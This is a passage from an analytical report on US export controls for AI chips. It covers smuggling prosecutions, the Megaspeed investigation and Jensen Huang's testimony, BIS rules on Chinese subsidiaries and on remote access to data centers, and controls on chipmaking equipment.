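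The case is also the best public evidence on how inspections work against a determined smuggler. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and an inspection by a Commerce Department officer in December. The real servers had already gone to China. Sun allegedly lied to the officer. The Justice Department described the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and did not say whether it worked. It may have backfired, because surveillance cameras recorded Sun preparing the dummies and prosecutors used the pictures.

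The timing of the inspection is at least as worrying as the trick, because the Commerce officer arrived about seven months after the busiest known period of diversion. Epoch AI notes that BIS had at some point put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer, so the agency had suspicions well before the indictment. But an inspection after the servers have left can support a prosecution without keeping any chips out of China.

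### Smaller cases and the official tally

The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a third case, in which Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a fourth case, in Florida, involving two US citizens and two Chinese nationals living in the United States.

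In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The four cases above would account for 13 of them, not counting Hsu's company. The departments also cited an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. That figure is much less informative because it covers penalties in every kind of export case, including those over chipmaking machines.

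The prosecutions are small relative to the smuggling trade, although seventeen defendants is a respectable number for cases this complicated and the sums involved are large. If Epoch AI's central assumption is right, about three quarters of the smuggled computing power has never been mentioned in an indictment or a newspaper.

### Megaspeed

The departments issued the statement to defend their handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centers and was an Nvidia partner. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Bloomberg and the New York Times have called Megaspeed the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports. C4ADS adds that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

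The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips rests largely on a reported gap between the number it imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. Bloomberg, whose figures Epoch AI quotes, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000, or 37 percent, might be in China, but they might also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not counted. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

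Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Renting was generally legal at the time, so only the alleged shipment of chips to China would be smuggling.

Much of what the public knows about the US investigation comes from unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* separates those claims from official statements, and the two kinds of evidence fit together like this:

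| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
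| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the Commerce investigators, saying that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler permitted it | Unnamed Commerce official |
| August 2025 | The investigators decline to meet; Kessler tells them to act "strictly by the book" | Unnamed Commerce official |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |

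Prosecutors had announced no charges by the start of December 2026. Singapore's police found no offense but gave Alice Huang a warning and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Inquiries there were continuing in November. Singapore had asked for American help in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance".

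The case became a political scandal in November 2026. On November 19, two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask whether his department had let a company with financial and personal links to the administration "interfere with enforcement activity", according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). BIS replied that it follows the rules in all its enforcement. Nvidia said that, as an American company, it consults department officials to answer questions and ask for guidance.

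Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also requested briefings from Nvidia and Commerce, a day before the Democrats' letter (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*).

The allegation of interference looks fairly weak on the public evidence so far. It was improper, or at least unwise, for a supplier's lawyer to approach investigators directly about a live case. But according to the same official, the staff refused to meet, and Kessler backed them within hours. Moving a case from a regulator to criminal prosecutors also normally makes it more serious. The joint statement doesn't settle the question, though, because it doesn't mention the August emails or give a date for the transfer.

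The slowness is harder to defend. BIS can add a company to the Entity List without proving a crime. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites a Financial Times report that Commerce had delayed listing Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "Commerce has the pen", and Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it". Agencies sometimes hold back a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason no longer applied after officials visited Megaspeed's premises and questioned its chief executive in June 2025. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to ask for a delay, but neither Commerce nor the Justice Department has given one.

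### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, two days after House investigators questioned him for more than 11 hours. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott, according to Mollman and Feldman. Huang had previously insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, and he repeated this in May 2025, the month Commerce asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed.

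In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers that it believed were diverting them or would do so. He said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, did not think Alice Huang was a spy, and had never given her confidential information. He also said he had come to recognize that no company could stop smuggling alone.

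The careful wording about belief matters because export law doesn't excuse a seller for failing to believe something obvious. BIS's rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. Whether Nvidia had such knowledge therefore depends on which warning signs it had, and when. To its credit, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the records request. The harder questions are about the billions of dollars of hardware Megaspeed had already bought.

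A Republican senator has demanded any letters in which Commerce told Nvidia about its concerns, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). If the letters contain specific early warnings, Huang's account becomes much harder to accept. If Commerce told Nvidia nothing before May 2025, the failure is at least partly the government's.

Senators of both parties were hostile. Scott raised the possibility of a "cover-up", and Elizabeth Warren called the affair a "huge national security scandal", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). But a Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

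Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and Huang said its chief security officer would now report directly to him. A company of Nvidia's size could have afforded these measures years ago.

### Money and inspectors

BIS had a budget of $191 million when the White House published the plan. CNAS estimated that the part for enforcing export controls was about $55 million a year and noted that this amount had fallen in real terms, even though BIS had taken on the Russia sanctions and the chip controls in 2022. Three smuggling cases reported in the press produced about $140 million in profits, and the purchases in the Super Micro indictment were worth 13 times BIS's entire budget.

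The administration requested $313 million for fiscal year 2026, an increase of 64 percent. Congress approved about $235 million, an increase of 23 percent, so Congress is responsible for the funding shortfall more than the White House is. Hiring and training investigators with the added money will also take time.

The plan's recommendation depends most on BIS's export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates. Before the plan, BIS had about a dozen worldwide. With help from other embassy staff and visiting agents, they carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year on every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Each officer covers several countries, which is why the plan singled out high-risk places that had no officer.

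Checks in China need the cooperation of China's Commerce Ministry, which has often delayed them. Since 2022, BIS has had a policy of penalizing Chinese companies when their government blocks a check for too long, first by restricting their access to American goods and eventually by putting them on the Entity List. This gives BIS some leverage over the buyers of licensed H200s, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips at addresses BIS doesn't know. The useful inspections are therefore mostly in the countries that chips pass through. Those also need the host government's consent, as the joint visit to Megaspeed with Singaporean officials illustrates.

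Enforcement may need fewer inspections than these difficulties suggest. In Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 89 percent. The true share is surely lower, because journalists and prosecutors find large schemes more easily than small ones. Even so, a few dozen surprise visits a year to the biggest buyers in Southeast Asia, soon after delivery, would probably do more to stop smuggling than several hundred checks spread evenly across the world. Smugglers could respond by splitting their orders among many small companies, but that would cost them more and involve more people who might expose them.

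CNAS proposed rewards for whistleblowers, modeled on a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and senators from both parties introduced a bill for this in April 2025. Rewards suit chip smuggling well because warehouse workers and brokers know things that don't appear in satellite images or customs forms, and the fines could pay for the rewards.

The best measure of whether the administration followed the plan would be the number of end-use checks on AI chips before and after July 2025. In their November statement, Commerce and Justice gave totals for defendants and penalties but not for inspections. The two checks known in detail suggest that officials continued an existing practice, since they inspected Megaspeed a month before the plan came out and the Super Micro buyer five months after it.

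### Cooperation with the intelligence agencies

A month before the AI Action Plan, CNAS proposed a very similar joint effort. It suggested that the director of national intelligence make export enforcement a top priority for intelligence collection, and that intelligence agencies and Commerce set up a joint team to analyze smuggling. The team would share leads with BIS and, where useful, with companies.

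Since 2010 the government has had a center for coordinating export enforcement, with a liaison officer from the intelligence agencies. The plan called for a new effort, but little suggests that one produced the recent cases. In announcing the Texas and Super Micro prosecutions, the Justice Department credited BIS and the FBI, and in Texas also Homeland Security Investigations, but no joint effort with the intelligence agencies. Commerce attributes the Megaspeed investigation to its own monitoring in 2024. Hsu's exports ended two months before the plan. These cases don't show that Commerce set up the new effort, but they are only weak evidence that it didn't, because an intelligence program could exist without a public announcement.

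Megaspeed is the obvious case to check for such cooperation, and the evidence so far is discouraging. According to unnamed sources, officials briefed Trump in October 2025 on Jensen Huang's relationship with a presumed spy, and senior officials circulated a classified memo about it before his trip to China in May 2026. Huang testified that the government never gave him a defensive briefing, the warning that officials can give to people whom a foreign service may be targeting. Singapore, which had Alice Huang within reach, complained that it got little help. Investigators may have had good reasons to withhold information from both Singapore and Nvidia's chief executive, particularly if they suspected Nvidia too. But if the unnamed sources are right, officials knew enough to warn the president and still left Nvidia, which sold the chips, to learn of their suspicions from the press.

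## Chinese companies' use of AI chips outside China

Chinese companies can use American AI chips without smuggling them into China, either by buying them through a subsidiary in Malaysia or by renting computing time from someone else's data center there. BIS has required licenses for sales to such subsidiaries since 2023, though for a year after May 2025 exporters had reason to doubt it was enforcing this. Renting from a foreign owner was mostly legal until November 19, 2026, when BIS began requiring licenses for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

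### How the rule on subsidiaries came into doubt

The 2023 requirement took effect on November 17 of that year. It covered both tiers of controlled chips, 3A090.a and the weaker 3A090.b, and computers containing them. It applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" that the buyer's headquarters or parent company was Chinese.

The Biden administration reorganized these rules in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on AI chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It created a worldwide license requirement for the more powerful .a chips and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), Tier 1 countries would be exempt from licensing, Tier 2 countries would have a presumption of approval, and Tier 3 countries,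 including China, a presumption of denial. BIS also meant the rule to limit China's use of data centers abroad. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply.

With a worldwide requirement in place, BIS no longer needed a separate provision for .a chips going to Chinese subsidiaries. It moved that provision from section 744.23 of its regulations into the new requirement in section 742.6 and left .b chips under section 744.23. As a result, the older requirement for .a chips depended on a rule that the next administration disliked.

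In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. But it did not repeal the rule, and exporters had to work out which parts of the regulations still mattered. One could read the announcement as covering the entire worldwide requirement, including the provision on subsidiaries. On that reading, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license for .b chips but not for Blackwells. That policy would make little sense, which is a good reason to doubt the reading, but the reading followed fairly naturally from where BIS had placed the wording.

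### The guidance of May 31, 2026

A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) responded to recent questions from exporters by confirming that the agency was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for .a chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered it. A follow-up on June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), confirmed that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

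BIS posted the guidance on a Sunday. An unsigned paper about the loophole, dated two days earlier, had circulated in Washington and contained the warning "The floodgates have quietly opened", according to a Reuters report carried by The Star, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). A chip industry source told Reuters that exporters had sold hundreds of thousands of the chips through the loophole, but Reuters did not name the source or explain how the source arrived at the figure. If the number was 200,000 and all of them were Blackwells with a TPP of 36,000, their combined TPP would equal that of about 455,000 H200s, nearly four times the upper estimate of Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in China by late October.

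Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already imposed the requirement by letter (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). This makes large direct sales by Nvidia to Chinese subsidiaries less likely. However, such a letter binds only its recipient, and server makers and distributors sell many of Nvidia's chips. If the source's number is roughly right, most of the sales probably went through them.

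Other evidence supports BIS's claim that the requirement had never lapsed. In its January 2026 rule on H200s (Federal Register, 2026), the agency wrote that it was keeping the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China. A presumption of denial makes sense only if the supplier needs a license. From at least January, then, a careful exporter should have known BIS's position, and one that sold Blackwells to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary without a license in April 2026 would have a weak excuse.

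The claim of continuity is less accurate on one point, because the requirement BIS said it was enforcing in 2026 was stricter than the 2023 version. The 2023 version applied only to exporters that knew the buyer was headquartered in China. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that the later version had no such condition, so BIS could penalize an exporter that had been deceived about who owned its customer. The AI Diffusion Rule had removed the condition when it moved the provision, and BIS kept that change while declining to enforce most of the rule.

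BIS let genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the export rules continue "until further notice" to use, store and service chips already sold. It also pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which Greenberg Traurig thought might signal more enforcement. Shutting down working data centers in friendly countries would have been harsh, since BIS had caused the confusion. But leaving the chips in place let Chinese companies keep the benefit of any sales made in the meantime.

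### Why renting was legal

A company that rents chips opens an account with the data center's operator and uploads its data and training code. The operator's chips run the code, and the company downloads the trained model.

In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its 2009 position that such rentals were outside its rules. The agency took a similar view of software, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Letting foreigners use a program on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it and did not receive code, a license key or controlled technology. This was a reasonable way to apply a law about moving goods and knowledge, but it became much less satisfactory once the most sensitive chips were used mainly for work that customers could do just as well from another country.

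In May 2025, however, BIS warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List if they trained models for Chinese parties and those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It could do so even if nobody had violated the export rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning posed little risk to companies training ordinary commercial models, such as a shopping assistant for Alibaba.

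Renting chips to Chinese companies is arguably better than selling them, because an operator can close a customer's account the same day that Washington changes its policy. If the administration wants Chinese companies to depend on American technology, rented chips give it more leverage than H200s delivered to China. However, a company that has already downloaded its trained model can run it on other chips after losing the account.

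### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress tried to close this gap before BIS did. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in April 2025, would let the Commerce Department license access to controlled items over a network. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes it as barring foreign entities from such access without a license. On January 12, 2026, Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, moved to pass it under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House passed it 369 to 22. BIS released its rule easing H200 sales to China the next day.

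The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. The chip measures planned for the defense bill reportedly include some that would restrict Chinese use of chips abroad.

The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act, giving BIS a stronger legal basis for restricting rentals than a regulation alone. Without it, BIS could restrict them only through its existing authority over the chips.

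### Twelve million TPP

BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad by regulating the supply of those chips to data centers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the supplier has knowledge that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. (In the rule, BIS calls AI "Super Intelligence," following an executive order that replaced the term.) The license requirement also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center operator in Johor bought chips for Malaysian customers and later wants to rent many of them to Tencent, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own license.

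A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. For the H200, with a TPP of about 15,832, the calculation is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

For a Blackwell chip with a TPP of 36,000, the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000, or about 333 chips. Ninety-four standard eight-chip H200 servers are below the limit, but 95 exceed it, as do five racks of 72 such Blackwells.

The 758 H200s alone draw only about half a megawatt, a small fraction of what a modern AI data center uses. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which match the H200's arithmetic speed on 16-bit numbers. Renting 757 H200s could supply that much chip time in roughly five months. The limit would prevent Chinese companies from training the largest current models on rented chips, but they could still repeat the training of V3.

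BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 757 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,570. These chips would be of limited use for training one large model, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites might make them linked. They would work well for serving customers, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model. The limit is therefore better suited to restricting training than use.

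The rule applies when the supplier knows about the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. BIS also requires suppliers and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. An operator that never asks who owns a large customer takes a considerable risk, because deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. The usual exception for foreign-made products with little American content doesn't apply, so the rule still covers a controlled American chip that a Taiwanese company builds into its own server.

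BIS reviews the applications case by case, so the rule lets it block large rentals but does not ban them. Oddly, when this rule is combined with the January rule, an application to supply H200s to Alibaba's own data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but an application to supply a Malaysian company that will rent the same chips to Alibaba does not. The distinction makes some sense because an independent operator can cut Alibaba off. The rule's effect depends largely on how strict BIS is, and its approval of nearly 880,000 chips for companies in China by May is a discouraging precedent for people who want rentals to stop.

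The rule has two important limits. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos on TikTok or products in an online store, because it considers them less of a security threat. Because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, it also does not appear to cover a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States. According to Bloomberg Government, the Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over that kind of access too.

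### Existing customers and the 90 days

A data center that was already providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies before the rule came out has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. The requirement seems to cover a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary that bought chips during the year when the rules were unclear and uses them for its parent. If so, BIS has partly withdrawn the tolerance it offered in May, at least for larger sites.

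The penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. The wording may also reflect some doubt about BIS's authority, since an operator that continues an old contract has not necessarily exported or transferred anything.

BIS went further in the rule by making claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that had served Chinese customers remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a good answer to any suggestion that they should have known better, because BIS had told the industry that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity.

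### Five countries and the foundries

The rule's other main change is that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the supplier reports them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

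Together with the requirement for rentals, this changes the position of companies in a country such as Malaysia as follows:

| Arrangement | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips for its own site in Malaysia | License needed, though exporters had doubts until May 2026 | License needed |
| Malaysian company buys chips for local customers | No license in practice | License needed |
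| Malaysian company buys chips to rent to Chinese companies above the limit | No license in practice | License needed |
| American company buys chips for its Malaysian site, with no Chinese use above the limit | No license in practice | No license, but the supplier must report |
| American company buys chips for its Malaysian site to rent to Chinese companies above the limit | No license in practice | License needed |

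The requirement should make smuggling harder, because BIS will see most large orders from non-American buyers in these countries before the chips leave the supplier. It could ask who a new company's customers are or inspect its building. Smugglers could move to a country that is not on the list, and BIS would then have to notice and add it. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which can wait months for a license. That fits the plan's aim of spreading American AI abroad, but it will be hard to justify to law-abiding Malaysian companies.

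The third change applies to foundries, which may not know whether a customer is a front for another company. In 2024, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another Chinese company were in Huawei's AI processors. Under a due diligence rule that BIS issued in January 2025, foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-center chip covered by 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, for instance through the standing of its designer.

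That presumption matters only where a 3A090.a chip needs a license. Once BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, a foundry could have much less trouble supplying a shell company in Singapore. Chris McGuire probably had this gap in mind in May 2026, when he objected that the guidance on subsidiaries did nothing to restore close scrutiny by foundries such as TSMC. The November rule restores much of that scrutiny by requiring a license in Singapore and the other four countries and leaving designers there with fewer ways to show that their chips are harmless.

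BIS also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would. This removed the control on model weights and several license exceptions. BIS had promised a "much simpler" replacement, and the new rule is 132 pages long, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It is simpler for exporters in one important way, because most friendly countries need no license for ordinary purchases. But the administration still adopted much of what the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to do, namely require licenses in countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries and limit China's use of data centers abroad.

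### Who wrote the rule

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered the rule and written its text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

The administration did not explain the statement. The White House may have taken the work away from Commerce because it had lost confidence in the department. Congress was criticizing Commerce over Megaspeed, and Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier. Alternatively, BIS officials may have disagreed with the rule and wanted exporters to know whose idea it was. The statement probably has little effect on the rule's validity, because Commerce issued the rule under its own authority. It could matter in practice, because BIS staff must now interpret the definitions and decide applications under a text they reportedly did not draft.

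The scandal probably affected the timing of the remote access rule more than the idea behind it. Washington was already considering limits on China's access to overseas data centers in August, according to *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026). Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

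The license requirement for rentals goes further than the AI Action Plan, which did not recommend limits on remote access. But it serves the plan's stated purpose of denying adversaries advanced computing power more plainly than any other chip rule the administration issued in those sixteen months. The five-country requirement is closer to the plan's recommendation that Commerce monitor countries where diversion was likely. However, the plan recommended doing this through intelligence and inspections, while the new requirement makes nearly every non-American buyer subject to licensing.

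### Reactions in Southeast Asia and the industry

Singapore's government, one of those most affected, responded cautiously. It called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, said her government was discussing the new requirements with American officials (Stan, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, 2026). She aimed to secure "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, 2026), which sounds like a request for easier licensing for companies that Singapore can vouch for.

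Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still said that operators should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). American cloud companies can still build in the region with few new restrictions, so Garekar (2026) seems to overstate the threat in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* by writing that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data center boom. Local operators whose main customers are Chinese face the greatest risk.

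Both governments had reason to be careful about what they said in public. BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. It could also put individual companies on the Entity List.

The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major implications for many kinds of business. It singled out the 12,000,000 TPP limit and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comments to BIS, which are due by January 19, 2027. BIS can change either provision after that date, but the rule applies in the meantime.

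### Whether BIS can enforce it

Inspectors cannot tell who is using the chips in a building by counting them. To find a violation, BIS would need customer contracts, payment records and logs of how much capacity each account used. The operator holds all of these records and has a financial interest in keeping its customers. American officials can ask for the records when an operator applies for a license, but getting them from a foreign company that never applied is much harder.

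Chinese companies can also rent chips through intermediaries. A Singaporean reseller might lease 2,000 H200s and pass most of the capacity to a developer in Shenzhen. BIS anticipated this by covering indirect access, but the data center's operator may see only the reseller's name, and proving that the operator knew about the developer could take years. Operators have some clues, such as large data transfers to China or a new company with no obvious way to pay for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

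The exemption for recommender systems is likely to cause the most enforcement problems. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power to choose videos for TikTok, and the chips that do this can also train language models. A company could describe a contract as recommendation work and then use the chips part of the time for training. Data center operators usually can't see exactly what a customer is running, and many customers would refuse to let them look. BIS could require technical monitoring as a license condition, but a company that claims the exemption doesn't need a license.

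The rule can still limit the largest rentals, because they are the hardest to hide. A Chinese developer that wants 50,000 of the latest chips in one place needs a big data center, a lot of electricity and a supplier that expects to keep buying from Nvidia. Few operators of that size would risk their future chip supply for one customer. Smaller rentals will probably continue with or without licenses. BIS's decisions on existing services, which need licenses by February 17, should provide the first real evidence of how it intends to treat large rentals.

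## Chipmaking equipment: sub-system controls, allies and the suspended ownership rule

Chinese companies would need fewer rented and smuggled chips if China could make enough good ones itself. It can't yet, mainly because its factories depend on machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The AI Action Plan recommended new controls on the parts inside those machines, but BIS does not appear to have published any. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed companies, but it suspended that rule about six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

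### The machines and their parts

Making a chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, which account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced factory. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the main types and the modules they depend on:

| Machine | What it does | Typical sub-systems |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern on the silicon wafer with light | Lasers, lenses or mirrors, precision stages |
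| Etching | Carves the pattern into the wafer with plasma | Vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators, gas delivery |
| Deposition | Adds thin films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time | Vacuum pumps, gas and chemical delivery |
| Ion implantation | Fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts | Ion sources, magnets, vacuum pumps |
| Metrology and inspection | Measures the wafer and looks for defects | Electron beams, optics, precision stages |
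| Cleaning | Removes contamination | Chemical delivery, fluid control |

The most complex of these is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It has more than 100,000 parts. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, at Washington's request. Chinese factories therefore use the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, for their best chips.

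Equipment makers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report on equipment sales by the House Select Committee on China. The German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying it.

Chinese toolmakers also depend on outside suppliers, many of them foreign. McGuire names Japan and the United States as the two largest suppliers of sub-systems. He estimates that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than the 90-nanometer generation, which first came to market in 2004. But Chinese toolmakers are improving, and their share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023.

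### How controls on machines miss the parts

The United States bans exports to anywhere in China of certain machines needed to make advanced chips, and of sophisticated components specially designed for those machines. Many other useful parts, such as vacuum pumps and power supplies, fall outside this ban because they also work in uncontrolled equipment. Washington has dealt with these parts mainly by restricting who can buy them, and has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List.

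This leaves two gaps. A Chinese toolmaker that is not on the list can still buy many American parts, and a listed one can buy similar parts from Japan or Europe. The second gap is probably larger, since manufacturers often design their tools to accept parts from several suppliers. According to Ball's testimony to the same subcommittee, *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), even some components of EUV machines are legal to sell to China.

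A new control on particular sub-systems would close the first gap, because exporters would need a license no matter who the Chinese buyer was. It would close the second gap only if allied governments adopted it too or BIS applied it to foreign-made parts. BIS would also have to write narrow technical limits to avoid requiring licenses for pumps bound for drug factories and university laboratories.

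The House committee recommended that BIS publish a proposed rule, let companies say confidentially which components are critical, and update the list every year. Asking companies is a sensible way to get information the government lacks, although those that sell parts to China have a reason to describe them as unimportant.

Critics usually object that cutting off parts will push China to make its own. The committee answers that China is already trying as hard as it can, and that its toolmakers may be unable to absorb more state money. It also argues that losing foreign components would force them to develop many difficult parts at once. This reasoning is persuasive for optics, where Chinese companies have nothing comparable to Zeiss's products and have turned to less efficient designs as a result. It is weaker for simpler parts that Chinese suppliers could soon make well enough, because a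 ban might mostly give those suppliers customers.

### $38 billion of equipment

Five companies make 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The House Select Committee on China obtained sales data from all five. Their sales in China reached $38 billion in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022, and made up 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of those sales. The committee did not accuse the toolmakers of breaking any law.

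China's purchases of lithography machines grew particularly fast. The committee calculated the share of ASML's machines, by number, that went to China:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV (the more advanced kind) | 26% | 45% | 70% |
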